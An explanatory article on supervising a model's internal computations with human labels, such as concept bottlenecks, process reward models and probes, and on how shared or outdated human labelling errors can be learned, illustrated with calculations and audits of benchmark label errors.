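# How supervising a model's internals with human labels can teach it human errors

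## What it means to supervise the inside of a model

Intermediate supervision means training a machine-learning model on targets for something it computes before its final answer. These targets usually come from people. For example, a doctor marks which signs of disease appear in a scan, or someone good at mathematics marks the line where a written solution goes wrong. Outcome supervision, the more familiar approach, uses only whether the final answer or prediction was right. People make mistakes and use some outdated categories, so a model that learns from their intermediate judgements may learn those errors too.

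An x-ray of a knee with osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joint, can be labeled in several ways. The patient can report how much the knee hurts. A radiologist can use the x-ray to grade the severity of the disease on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4, or list visible features, such as bone spurs or a narrowed gap between the bones. Slides from the National Academies describe the choice of label as one between learning from the radiologist and listening to the patient.

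A network that predicts the pain score or the grade directly from pixels learns by outcome supervision, though the grade is a doctor's opinion. In intermediate supervision, the list of features shapes what the network computes before it produces the score or the grade. Each entry on the list is a concept label, a person's statement that a named feature is present in an example.

### Concept bottlenecks

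The strictest way to use concept labels is a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts the labelled concepts and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one for knee x-rays. They gave one layer of an ordinary image network ten units and trained each unit to match a different feature that radiologists had recorded. A small second network then computed a severity grade from the ten outputs.

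Call the first part g and the second part f. Then g turns an image x into concept predictions, and f turns those predictions into an answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the pair:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from x-rays, while f learns to predict the grade from the radiologists' own concept labels. The two parts only meet at test time, when f has to work with g's imperfect predictions.
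- In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions, so f can adjust to the errors that g tends to make.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once, and the training process minimises a single sum:

total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

A loss measures how far predictions are from their targets. The task loss compares f(g(x)) with the correct answer, and the concept loss compares g(x) with the concept labels. The developers choose λ (lambda), the weight on the concept loss. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no effect, and the model is an ordinary network trained from end to end. At very large λ, g is trained almost entirely to match the labels, and the result approaches sequential training. At values in between, training can move a predicted concept away from its label if that improves the final answer.

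With a small λ, a unit called "bone spur" can stop tracking bone spurs. Koh and colleagues tested for this by replacing the model's concept predictions with the radiologists' values. This helped a lot in most of their x-ray models, and correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, similar corrections slightly increased the error.

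The general name for this problem is leakage, which means that a model's concept scores carry information beyond the concepts' meaning. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, demonstrated it on a toy task where the answer is "yes" if either of two concepts is present. With λ = 0.01, the scores for the first concept resembled the task's answer more than the concept itself. In a more worrying case they describe, a model uses concepts such as tumour grade to recommend cancer treatment from a local biopsy, but the right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread. Training can then encode information about the spread in the "tumour grade" score, and a clinician who corrects the grade unknowingly erases that information.

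*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) formally defines a concept as leaking information about the task when I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where Ĉ is the model's internal version of the concept, C is the human label, Y is the answer, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Leakage can occur under sequential training as well as joint training, even though sequential training doesn't use the final task to train g. For example, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that a network's score for "is this handwritten digit a 4?" also preserved much of the main way in which the digit images differ from one another.

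One can prevent leakage by training the two parts independently and rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before f receives it, but f can then use only the concepts people thought to label. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model often needs some leakage, and that with suitable training people can still correct such a model. Most earlier work treated leakage simply as a defect. The disagreement matters for the inheritance of human error because only a leaky bottleneck gives the model a way around a wrong or missing label. The leaky model may therefore be more accurate while its readable concepts misrepresent how it reached its predictions.

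### Forms that nudge instead of force

An auxiliary loss is an extra training target that shapes a network's internals without making the answer depend on the concept predictions. The sum of losses can look the same as before, but the concept predictions are now on a side branch, so if a radiologist corrects "bone spur" there, the predicted grade doesn't change. Koh and colleagues also tested this approach on naming bird species from photographs. The network with an auxiliary loss got 16.2% wrong, against 17.5% for the standard network and 19.9% for the joint bottleneck. Some bottleneck models fall in between, with human concepts that influence the answer but don't limit it, because a side channel also carries unlabelled information from the image to the answer.

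With language models, the intermediate product is often a written solution. A step label is a judgement of whether one step in the solution is correct, and a process reward model is a model trained on step labels to score the steps of new solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, with "neutral" covering steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. The solver doesn't learn from these labels directly. Developers can use the process reward model to pick the best of many finished solutions, which leaves the solver unchanged, or use its scores as a reward to train the solver further. Written steps are "inside" the model in a looser sense than a network's units are, since they are text that the model produces before its answer.

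People now supply only part of this supervision. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) sorts the sources of step labels into human, automated and semi-automated. Human labels are only one source because labelling steps by hand is hard to scale, according to Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, a model writes a judgement of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution, and the model is rewarded only for the verdict. The step judgements should improve because better checking leads to better verdicts. This method needs no human step labels, but it still needs correct outcomes to train against.

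A probe, the weakest case of internal supervision, is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activity. Developers normally train the probe after the model is finished, so a wrong label damages the probe but not the model. Belinkov stresses in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same distinction. Belinkov describes experiments in which erasing properties that a probe could read with high accuracy did not necessarily reduce the model's performance on its own task by much. People also have to choose the property in advance, so a probe tests for categories they already have.

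The labels used to train a probe can still affect the model if developers use the probe's scores as a training signal. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this method to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open language model. A larger model with web search graded claims as supported or invented, and probes were trained to predict such grades. The probes' scores were then part of the reward when the smaller model tried to retract or correct its claims. The full system made 58% fewer false claims. About 10 of those 58 points came from the model becoming more accurate by default, and the rest came from how it handled claims the probes had flagged. The grader here was a machine, but a probe that imitates any grader, human or machine, will also imitate the grader's errors.

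### Why people do it anyway

One reason to train a network on human concepts, rather than on outcomes alone, is that its predictions are easier for people to interpret. A doctor can look at a bottleneck and see that the network predicted severe arthritis because it detected a narrowed joint. That reason is harder to recover from a network trained without concepts. When Koh and colleagues trained probes on their standard x-ray network, the average error on the concepts was 0.68, against about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. They take this as a reason to train on known concepts directly. That is fair if the aim is a model that uses a doctor's concepts, but the comparison doesn't show which network represents the disease more accurately.

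Readable concepts also let people correct a model's mistakes. The radiologist who sees that a "bone spur" is really a flaw in the image can change that one value and get a new prediction. For written reasoning, Lightman and colleagues emphasise that a step label gives the location of an error, while a wrong final answer only shows that there is one somewhere. Step labels can also catch a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

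Then there is the cost of data. On the knee x-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data matched the standard network trained on all of it. The bird photographs showed no comparable saving. Koh and colleagues worked out a simplified case that suggests when to expect one. If every relationship is linear and the training set is very large, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

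((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input values, and σ_C² and σ_Y² are the amounts of noise in the concept labels and the final labels. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and concept labels a tenth as noisy as the final ones, the ratio is about 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the avoidable error. As the concept labels get noisier the advantage shrinks toward nothing. The derivation assumes noise with no lean in any direction, though, and human mistakes often have one.

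### Three ways for a label to be wrong

A random error is a labelling mistake that is independent of the example and of other labellers' mistakes, such as accidentally clicking "brown wings" for a black crow. The bird dataset probably has many of these, since a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds supplied each concept label. Koh and colleagues dealt with the noise by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, they marked all crows as black-winged.

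Voting doesn't correct a shared error, a mistake that most labellers make on the same kind of example. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that looks for inflammation at the root of a tooth, mentions a label with a sensitivity of 0.27 against histopathology, meaning that it identified only 27% of the cases confirmed by examining the tissue. If a diseased tooth looks healthy on an x-ray, a second and third expert reading the same x-ray will tend to miss the disease as well, and their agreement will make the wrong label look reliable.

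An outdated category is one that no longer matches what is known, even when it is applied correctly. The Kellgren-Lawrence scale dates from 1957, and the National Academies slides trace it to studies of coal miners in Lancashire, England, with no mention of the miners' race or sex. A radiologist can apply the scale perfectly and still leave out something that matters, so retraining the radiologist wouldn't fix the problem. Networks trained on patients' pain have since picked up signals in knee x-rays that the scale misses.

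### The measurement problem

To find out whether a model has absorbed any of these errors, a study must compare it with a reference standard, which is whatever the study treats as the truth when scoring the model. Ideally, this standard would follow the task structure, meaning the features and relations that determine the right answer, whatever people believe about them. But very often it consists of more labels from the same people, or from other people following the same rules.

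Suppose 30 of 100 teeth are diseased, and experts reading x-rays find 8 of them, roughly the sensitivity above, with no false alarms. A network that copies the experts exactly will score 100% on a test they labelled. A better network that finds 20 of the diseased teeth, including those 8, and also raises no false alarms will disagree with the experts on 12 teeth and score 88%. Measured against the tissue, the copy is correct on 78 teeth and the better network on 90. The test ranks the worse network higher, and a larger test set labelled the same way would only make that ranking look more certain.

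In medicine, a closely related problem is called incorporation bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, it occurs when the test under study forms part of the reference standard, which makes the test look more accurate than it is, and it often arises when the standard relies on a clinician's judgement. In traditional Chinese medicine, for example, researchers have scored readings of a patient's tongue against diagnoses that may themselves have depended on the tongue. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* concludes that no statistical adjustment across studies can restore the missing independence. Reporting rules do little to expose the problem. According to the periodontitis review, five guidelines for diagnostic and AI studies require a description of the reference standard, but none requires studies to report whether it was independent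 of the test.

The knee x-ray bottleneck has the same weakness. Its error was 0.418 of a grade, against 0.441 for the standard network, but both were measured against grades that radiologists assign using the ten labelled features. For patients whose knees never reached grade 2, the dataset had no readings of features other than joint narrowing, so the researchers set those concept labels to zero. A network that correctly spotted a small bone spur in one of those knees would be marked wrong.

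Koh and colleagues point out that medical tasks are often defined by standard concepts, as when doctors define osteoarthritis partly by the presence of bone spurs. If a model's job is to produce the grade a radiologist would give, it succeeds by agreeing with radiologists. But that agreement is not enough when someone uses the grade to decide whether a patient's pain comes from the knee.

The first question to ask about any study in this area is where its reference standard came from. A patient's own report, a tissue sample or a mathematical answer that a computer can check is more likely to reveal a labeller's error than a second labeller with the same training. These standards can still miss errors. Lightman and colleagues graded solutions by automatically checking the final answer, and they note that this gives full marks to a solution that reaches the correct answer by faulty reasoning.

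## Theory: which label errors average out and which are learned

A network trained on many examples mostly learns the label that usually goes with each kind of input. One-off labeling errors therefore tend to average out, but the network tends to learn errors that labelers make repeatedly on the same kind of input. Some short calculations show when each happens.

### Mistakes with no pattern

Take the concept label "this knee has a bone spur". Among x-rays that look alike, let p be the share of knees that really have a spur. A tired labeller flips each label with probability ρ (rho), whatever the x-ray shows. The recorded "yes" labels then come from real spurs that escaped flipping and from clear knees that didn't, so the recorded rate of "yes" is

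p(1 − ρ) + (1 − p)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)p

With p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.3, this comes to 0.66, well below 0.9, but a network that gives the more common answer will still answer "yes". As long as ρ is below one half, the recorded rate rises whenever p rises and crosses one half where p does, so the errors don't change which answer is more common. Anyone who knows ρ can also recover the true rate: (0.66 − 0.3)/0.4 = 0.9.

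These slips multiply the number of examples needed by at least six. The recorded rate is only 0.16 above one half, while the true rate is 0.4 above it, and the number of examples needed to detect a difference from one half grows with the inverse square of that difference. At ρ = 0.5 the labels carry no information.

With more than two possible answers, a network can tolerate far worse labels. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on 50,000 images of handwritten digits after replacing some of the labels with random wrong digits. They did this once, before training, so repeated passes over an image couldn't average out its wrong label. The network misclassified 1.01% of test images when trained on clean labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

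The last figure is less surprising given how the wrong labels were distributed. Of every 100 images of a 4, about 20 kept the label 4, and the remaining 80 were split among the other nine digits, at about nine each. So 4 was still the most common label by more than two to one. If all 80 wrong labels had been 9s, the network would have learned to call a 4 a 9. The correct label stops being the most common at an error rate of 90% if the mistakes are evenly spread, but at 50% if they all land on the same wrong digit.

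Guan and colleagues also calculated that a correct digit label carries about 2.3 nats of information (a nat is a unit like the bit), while a label that is wrong 80% of the time carries 0.044. By that measure, 60,000 bad labels should be as useful as 60,000 × 0.044/2.3, or about 1,150, good ones. In practice, about 1,000 clean labels gave similar results. Each bad label was therefore about 2% as useful as a clean one, and the network did well because there were so many of them. Guan and colleagues say that a network can outdo its teacher in this way "provided the teacher's errors are random".

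### Mistakes with a pattern

In *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) set out the standard terms for label noise. Noise is "completely at random" if every label has the same chance of being wrong, "at random" if the chance depends only on the true answer, and "not at random" if it also depends on the example itself. They expect random human slips to be easy to fix, and mistakes on examples that people find difficult to be harder to fix.

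Noise that depends on the true answer can already cause errors. The dental x-ray labels mentioned earlier caught only 27% of diseased teeth. Suppose the experts miss diseased teeth at random and never raise a false alarm. If the true rate of disease is p, the recorded rate is 0.27p, which can't exceed 0.27. A network that calls a tooth diseased only when the recorded rate passes one half will never do so, even for a kind of tooth that is always diseased. The noise doesn't change the ranking of teeth from least to most suspicious, so a lower cut-off would fix the problem. Choosing that cut-off requires an estimate of how many diseased teeth the experts miss, which the x-ray labels can't provide.

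The damage is worse when people get a particular kind of example wrong. Suppose labellers usually mistake spurs in one awkward position for a flaw in the image, so that ρ is 0.8 on those x-rays. With p = 0.9, the recorded rate of "yes" is 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.26, and the network learns "no". With ten such x-rays, the recorded share typically differs from 0.26 by about 0.14, so chance could occasionally produce a "yes" majority. With 1,000, it differs by about 0.014, so chance will practically never do so, and more data reinforces the mistake.

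### What voting can fix

The usual remedy for bad labels is to collect several and take the majority. If five labellers are each wrong 30% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that three or more are wrong is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

So voting cuts the error rate from 30% to about 16%. With 25 labellers it falls below 2%.

If all the labellers share a mistake on 10% of cases and still make the independent slips on the other 90%, the majority of five votes is wrong about 25% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.163). Twenty-five votes reduce that to around 12%, but no number of votes will bring it below 10%.

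Keeping only the examples on which all five labellers agree raises the share of wrong labels here from 25% under a simple majority to about 40%. All five are right on only 17% of the ordinary cases, so most of those are dropped. They agree on every case with the shared mistake, so all of those are kept. Real cases won't divide this neatly into two groups, and audits are needed to find out how often real labellers err together.

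Software for finding wrong labels has a similar weakness. Many such tools train a model on the data and flag the labels to which the model assigns low probability. The model will assign high probability to a mistake that everyone makes consistently, and it may assign low probability to a correct label on an unusual example. Chibane and colleagues planted five wrong labels in each class of a toy dataset where one class made up only 10% of the examples. The ten labels that an ordinary detector ranked as most suspect all belonged to the rare class. When the model was adjusted so that its confidence matched its accuracy, the detector flagged examples from both classes.

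Keeping track of who gave which label can also help. Guan and colleagues tested this on retinal photographs that doctors had graded for diabetic eye disease. Two doctors gave the same image the same grade 55.4% of the time, while a doctor regrading an image matched their own earlier grade 70.7% of the time. If every disagreement came from a momentary slip, doctors would differ from themselves about as often as from each other, so some of the disagreement must come from lasting differences between doctors. The researchers gave their network a separate output for each doctor and used training to set the weight of each output. The error rate on the five-grade scale fell from 23.83% to 20.58%.

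That method can discount a habit peculiar to one doctor, but it can't detect a habit that all the doctors share. Three retina specialists graded the test photographs and discussed each disagreement until they reached consensus. Their grades were better than a single opinion, but they were still opinions based on photographs.

### Models that beat the people they copy

Psychologists have long known that an imitation of a person's judgement can be better than the original, because it removes the person's slips. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used 861 patients' scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, to rate how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient seemed. Every patient had 11 scores, and for each psychologist Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of these scores to that psychologist's ratings, without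 using the patients' diagnoses.

The typical psychologist's ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical weighted sum correlated 0.31. The models were more accurate than the psychologists they copied in 86% of cases. When Goldberg fitted them on a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better 79% of the time. His explanation is that people get bored, tired or distracted and give different ratings to the same profile, while a formula always gives it the same score.

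The gain is small, however. In Goldberg's equations, a model of a psychologist achieves a correlation of G × R, where R is the highest correlation any weighted sum of the scores could achieve and G measures how closely the psychologist's weighted sum tracks the best one. Here R was 0.46 and G was 0.68, which gives 0.31. Removing inconsistency raised the typical psychologist's correlation from 0.28 to 0.31. The rest of the gap to 0.46 came from giving the scores the wrong weights, which a model of the psychologist copies.

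Averaging all 29 psychologists did a little better, at 0.35. A model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the slips. Even for the average, G was only 0.72. If each psychologist had misjudged the weights in their own way, averaging 29 of them should have cancelled much more of the error, so they probably misjudged the weights in similar ways. Goldberg quotes an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges have "common misconceptions" about a piece of information, a model of the judges will have them too. The diagnoses he used as the reference standard also came from clinicians, so a misconception common to the whole profession wouldn't have shown up as an error.

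A result in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) is a serious objection to reading this as distilled expertise. Dawes and a colleague, Corrigan, replaced the psychologists' weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each score's effect. On the same patients, the random formulas averaged a correlation of 0.30, and a formula that weighted every score equally reached 0.34. The psychologists' weights seem to have added almost nothing. People contributed by choosing what to measure and judging whether each measure should raise or lower the prediction.

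Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. He cites a study by Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each biopsy, and then rated the overall severity. The severity ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the recorded features did predict survival. This is an argument for a concept bottleneck in which experts supply the concept labels and a model learns from outcomes how to combine them. Such a bottleneck depends heavily on having a good list of features.

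### Copying a crowd

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this result for generative models, which learn to imitate the outputs of many people. It defines transcendence as a model earning a higher average reward than the best of the experts who produced its training data.

Suppose three chess players each find the best move in a different third of positions and guess among ten legal moves in the rest. In any given position, one player finds the best move and the other two each pick it a tenth of the time. A model that imitates all three perfectly will give the best move a probability of (1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.4, and each of the other moves about 0.07. If the model picks moves with those probabilities, it plays the best move 40% of the time, as often as each player does, but if it always picks the most probable move, it plays the best move every time.

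Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable output. Zhang and colleagues show that sampling at low temperature, where that preference is strong, amounts to taking a majority vote among the experts. They also prove that, in their setup, where every expert is equally likely to supply each training example, a model that samples from its learned probabilities unchanged can never beat the best expert, because its reward is the average of the experts' rewards.

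They tested the idea by training models on human chess games from the website Lichess, with a cap on the players' ratings. At a temperature near zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The improvement came mainly from a limited number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weaker players do reasonably well until they blunder at a key moment.

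The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that those players' mistakes were less varied. In common positions, the moves in that dataset were less varied than those in the datasets from weaker players. Random errors may account for the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't account for the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000.

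The paper describes the effect as the removal of errors and reports no evidence that low temperature leads to new abstract reasoning. The method can also backfire. If two of the three imaginary players prefer the same bad move, ordinary sampling still picks the good one a third of the time, while low-temperature sampling never does. This is a concern when a single weak supervisor trains a stronger model, because one supervisor's mistakes are likely to have a pattern and there are no other supervisors to outvote them.

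### What a concept list leaves out

Labels that contain no mistakes can still limit a model if they leave out something that matters. Suppose a patient's pain is y = a + b, where a is joint narrowing and b is some feature that radiologists don't record. If a and b are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of y is 2σ². A model with a strict bottleneck that admits only a can at best predict a plus the mean of b. This prediction accounts for σ² of the variance, so the model explains at most half of the variation in pain. Training on more x-rays or measuring a more carefully doesn't raise that limit.

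If a and b are positively correlated, with correlation r, the bottleneck can explain a larger fraction of the variance, (1 + r)/2. A correlation of 0.6 raises the limit from 50% to 80%. But the best prediction then multiplies a by 1.6, because a also stands in for the missing feature. A doctor who reads the model will think narrowing causes more pain than it does, and a treatment that widened the joint without affecting b would relieve less pain than the model predicts.

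An outdated category can have the same effect. A radiologist who perfectly applies an old grading scale provides an accurate a but no b, and the model can exceed the limit only if its score for a also contains some information about b.

### The pull of an auxiliary target

An auxiliary loss affects the model less directly than a strict bottleneck does. The simplest case has a single internal number, h. The task would work best if h equalled t, while the human label asks for c. Training minimises

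(h − t)² + λ(h − c)²

where λ is the weight on the human target. Setting the derivative to zero gives (h − t) + λ(h − c) = 0, and therefore

h = (t + λc)/(1 + λ)

So h is a weighted average of the two targets. If t = 10 and c = 6, then λ = 1 gives h = 8. With λ = 0.01, h is about 9.96, and the human error has almost no effect. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula, so if the labels are consistently 6, collecting more of them doesn't change h.

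Real networks usually have more room than this. A layer may contain hundreds of units, so a network can satisfy both targets by storing 10 in some units for the task and 6 in others for the human label. This may be one reason an auxiliary loss helped the bird classifier and a strict bottleneck didn't. The targets still conflict when they have to share units, either because the network is small or because its designers tied a particular unit to the label. Real networks also don't receive t directly. They have to find useful internal values by trial and error from final answers, and a rough human hint can help with that search even if it is slightly wrong.

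### What correct steps are worth

The case for human steps is strongest on problems where final answers alone give a learner almost no guidance. Parity is the classic example. The input is a string of, say, 32 bits, and the answer is whether a hidden set of 16 positions contains an odd or even number of 1s. There are about 600 million possible sets. A guess that gets 15 of the 16 positions right predicts the answer no better than a coin toss, because the wrong position changes the result half the time. A network that learns by small improvements therefore gets no sign that it is close.

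Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, added intermediate labels. For 32 bits, the labels give the parity of each pair of hidden positions, then of each group of four, then of each group of eight, and so on until the last step gives the answer. Each step depends on just two earlier values, so it is easy to learn. The paper proves that with these labels a simple recurrent network learns the task in a number of training updates that grows polynomially with input length. Without the labels, ordinary gradient descent needs exponentially many updates.

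Wies and colleagues found the same gap in practice. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) easily learned the 32-bit task with intermediate labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than 2 million training steps. The result extends beyond parity to any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, provided people can supply enough correct intermediate labels. The researchers leave open how few labels would be enough and which practical tasks need them.

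On parity, correct steps mostly save computation. An algorithm that solves systems of equations could identify the hidden set from a few dozen correct answers, but gradient descent doesn't learn by solving equations. In other research, which assumes unlimited computing time, correct steps can also greatly reduce the number of examples needed.

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure the value of a chain of thought, meaning the written-out steps between a question and its answer. Take any rule that gives wrong answers on more than a fraction ε of inputs, and let q be the share of inputs on which it matches the correct rule in both its steps and its answer. The information in the chain, I, is the smallest value of −log q among all such rules. The number of examples that suffices is

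(log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I

where |H| is the number of candidate rules and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With answers alone, ε takes the place of I. Say a faulty rule gives a wrong answer on 1% of inputs but goes through different steps on half of them. An answer exposes it 1% of the time. For the steps, −log 0.5 is about 0.69, so an example with steps is worth about 69 examples without them.

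Showing the intermediate steps saves much more data on some tasks than on others. In one simulation, the task was to learn a simple machine that moves between a few internal states as it reads a string of ten symbols. Showing the sequence of states cut the data needed by a factor of between 100 and 1,000, in line with a predicted factor of about 600. In another, where a rule generated 16 bits one after another, showing the steps cut the data needed by a factor of about five.

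The number of examples a learner needs can also depend on the length of the reasoning. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) considers a fixed rule that writes T symbols in turn, the last of which is the answer. It proves that, for any family of rules that is learnable in the usual sense, a learner who receives all T symbols doesn't need more examples as T grows. If the learner receives only the final symbol, the number of examples needed can stay flat, grow in proportion to T, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the family of rules.

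The advantage of training on steps is limited. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that if n examples with M-symbol chains are enough to reach an error of ε/24, then (40M/ε)(1 + n) examples with answers only are enough to reach an error of ε. So steps can't make a task learnable from a handful of examples if it would need infinitely many with answers only. However, the proof has the learner try every possible chain for its training questions, and the number of possible chains doubles with each extra symbol. The theorem therefore limits how much data the steps can save but not how much computing time, which is why it doesn't conflict with the result on parity.

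### When the steps are wrong

These savings depend on the steps being correct. Altabaa and colleagues prove that training on steps never hurts when some rule available to the learner reproduces both the steps and the answers. They also construct a case where one available rule gets every answer right but no available rule reproduces the steps. All the rules then score equally badly on the training measure, so the learner has no basis for choosing the good one, which training on answers alone would have found.

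A human mistake can create this kind of mismatch. In the parity task, the people writing the steps might have one position wrong, using bit 7 where they should use bit 5. Their labels are consistent, and a network can learn them quickly, but the answer they lead to is right on exactly half of all inputs. If the training data also includes correct final answers, the network only has to find which position to drop and which to add. There are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to do that, compared with 600 million possible sets at the start. Flawed steps can therefore still be useful if the training data contains correct outcomes and the model is free to depart from the steps.

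How much weight the steps should get depends on how much outcome data there is. The single number h from earlier can show this too. Suppose the network has to estimate t from n outcomes, each of which is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 40. The estimate has a variance of v = 1600/n. If the human label is off by a fixed amount b, the expected squared error of h is

(v + λ²b²)/(1 + λ)²

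and the best choice of λ is v/b². With t = 10 and c = 6, b² is 16, and the expected squared errors are:

| Number of outcomes | No human target (λ = 0) | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 15.7 | 8 |
| 300 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.158 | 4.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0031 | 4.00 |

With 100 outcomes, a human label that is wrong by 40% halves the error. A weight of 1 stops helping at about 300 outcomes and does harm beyond that, because it keeps the error from falling below 4. With a million outcomes, even a weight of 0.01 slightly increases the error. A strict bottleneck, which must match the human label exactly, would have an error of 16 in every row.

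Intermediate supervision therefore reduces the amount of data needed at the start, but it adds a fixed bias, b, that no amount of further data removes. If the labellers' mistakes were purely random, averaging more labels would shrink b toward zero. Choosing λ well requires some idea of b, which developers can't learn from more labels by the same people.

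## Audits of human labels: how often people are wrong, and whether they are wrong together

Auditors take labels that others have treated as correct and check them again with more time, more people or better evidence. This sometimes reveals mistakes that the original labellers shared.

### Errors in well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten image, text and sound datasets that researchers use to compare models. Checking every example by hand would have cost too much, so they used software to flag doubtful labels and showed those examples to workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Five workers reviewed each flagged example, and the original label counted as an error if fewer than three supported it.

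On average, 51% of the flagged labels checked were errors. Error rates across the datasets averaged 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. The rate for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was about 6%.

These are minimum figures, because nobody had checked the labels that the software passed. For ImageNet, experts then reviewed a sample of those labels, spending 67 seconds on each image compared with the workers' 5, and rejected 16%. Since the software had passed 89% of all the images, this adds about 14 percentage points and brings the total to about 20%. But in nearly half of that 20%, the original label and another one are both right, for example because two objects are visible.

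The audit had errors of its own. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) rechecked the flagged film and product reviews with stricter controls because some workers had spent implausibly little time reading. The number of labels judged wrong fell from 725 to 541 among 1,310 film reviews, and from 732 to 510 among 1,000 product reviews. On the product reviews, the second audit accepted 328 labels that the first had rejected and rejected 106 that the first had accepted. Workers in the first audit had agreed about product reviews only slightly more often than expected by chance.

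Northcutt and colleagues also compared 34 image models on the original and corrected ImageNet labels. The ranking of the models barely changed on the full test set, but it nearly reversed on the 1,428 images where the workers had agreed on a new label. On these images, NASNet-large fell from first under the old labels to 29th under the new ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes.

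But the way they selected these images probably exaggerates the effect. The software flagged labels using the predictions of another network, ResNet-50, and a correction counted only if it matched the label the software proposed. This favours networks that resemble ResNet-50, which came second on the corrected labels.

### Errors in an exam written by experts

Experts make mistakes too. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 very hard questions, collected from specialists, for testing language models. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy. The company FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers conflicted with published research. The exam's organisers later found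 about 18% in their own check.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions, 16 of which had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, one question about metal fatigue requires the solver to assume a maximum number of stress cycles. The reference answer uses ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a model that uses one million is marked wrong even if its reasoning is sound.

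Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, audited all of Humanity's Last Exam. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its written solution, AI models repeatedly attempted the question, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689.

Many of these revisions changed only the formatting or the explanation, so 73% is not the share of answers that were wrong. The test scores allow a better estimate. AI models gained about 8 to 12 percentage points on the whole text-only exam and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer the auditors had changed. The first gain is about a quarter of the second, so the auditors must have changed the wording or answer of about a quarter of the text questions. The gains are weaker evidence that the changes were correct, because the auditors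 had used similar models' attempts to help find and repair the errors.

The auditors rejected the written solutions more often than the answers. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, they rejected 37% of the answers and 66% of the solutions. In chemistry, they accepted 67% of the answers but rejected 70% of the solutions. Many of the faults were missing steps or garbled notation, but a model trained on human reasoning steps would learn from those too.

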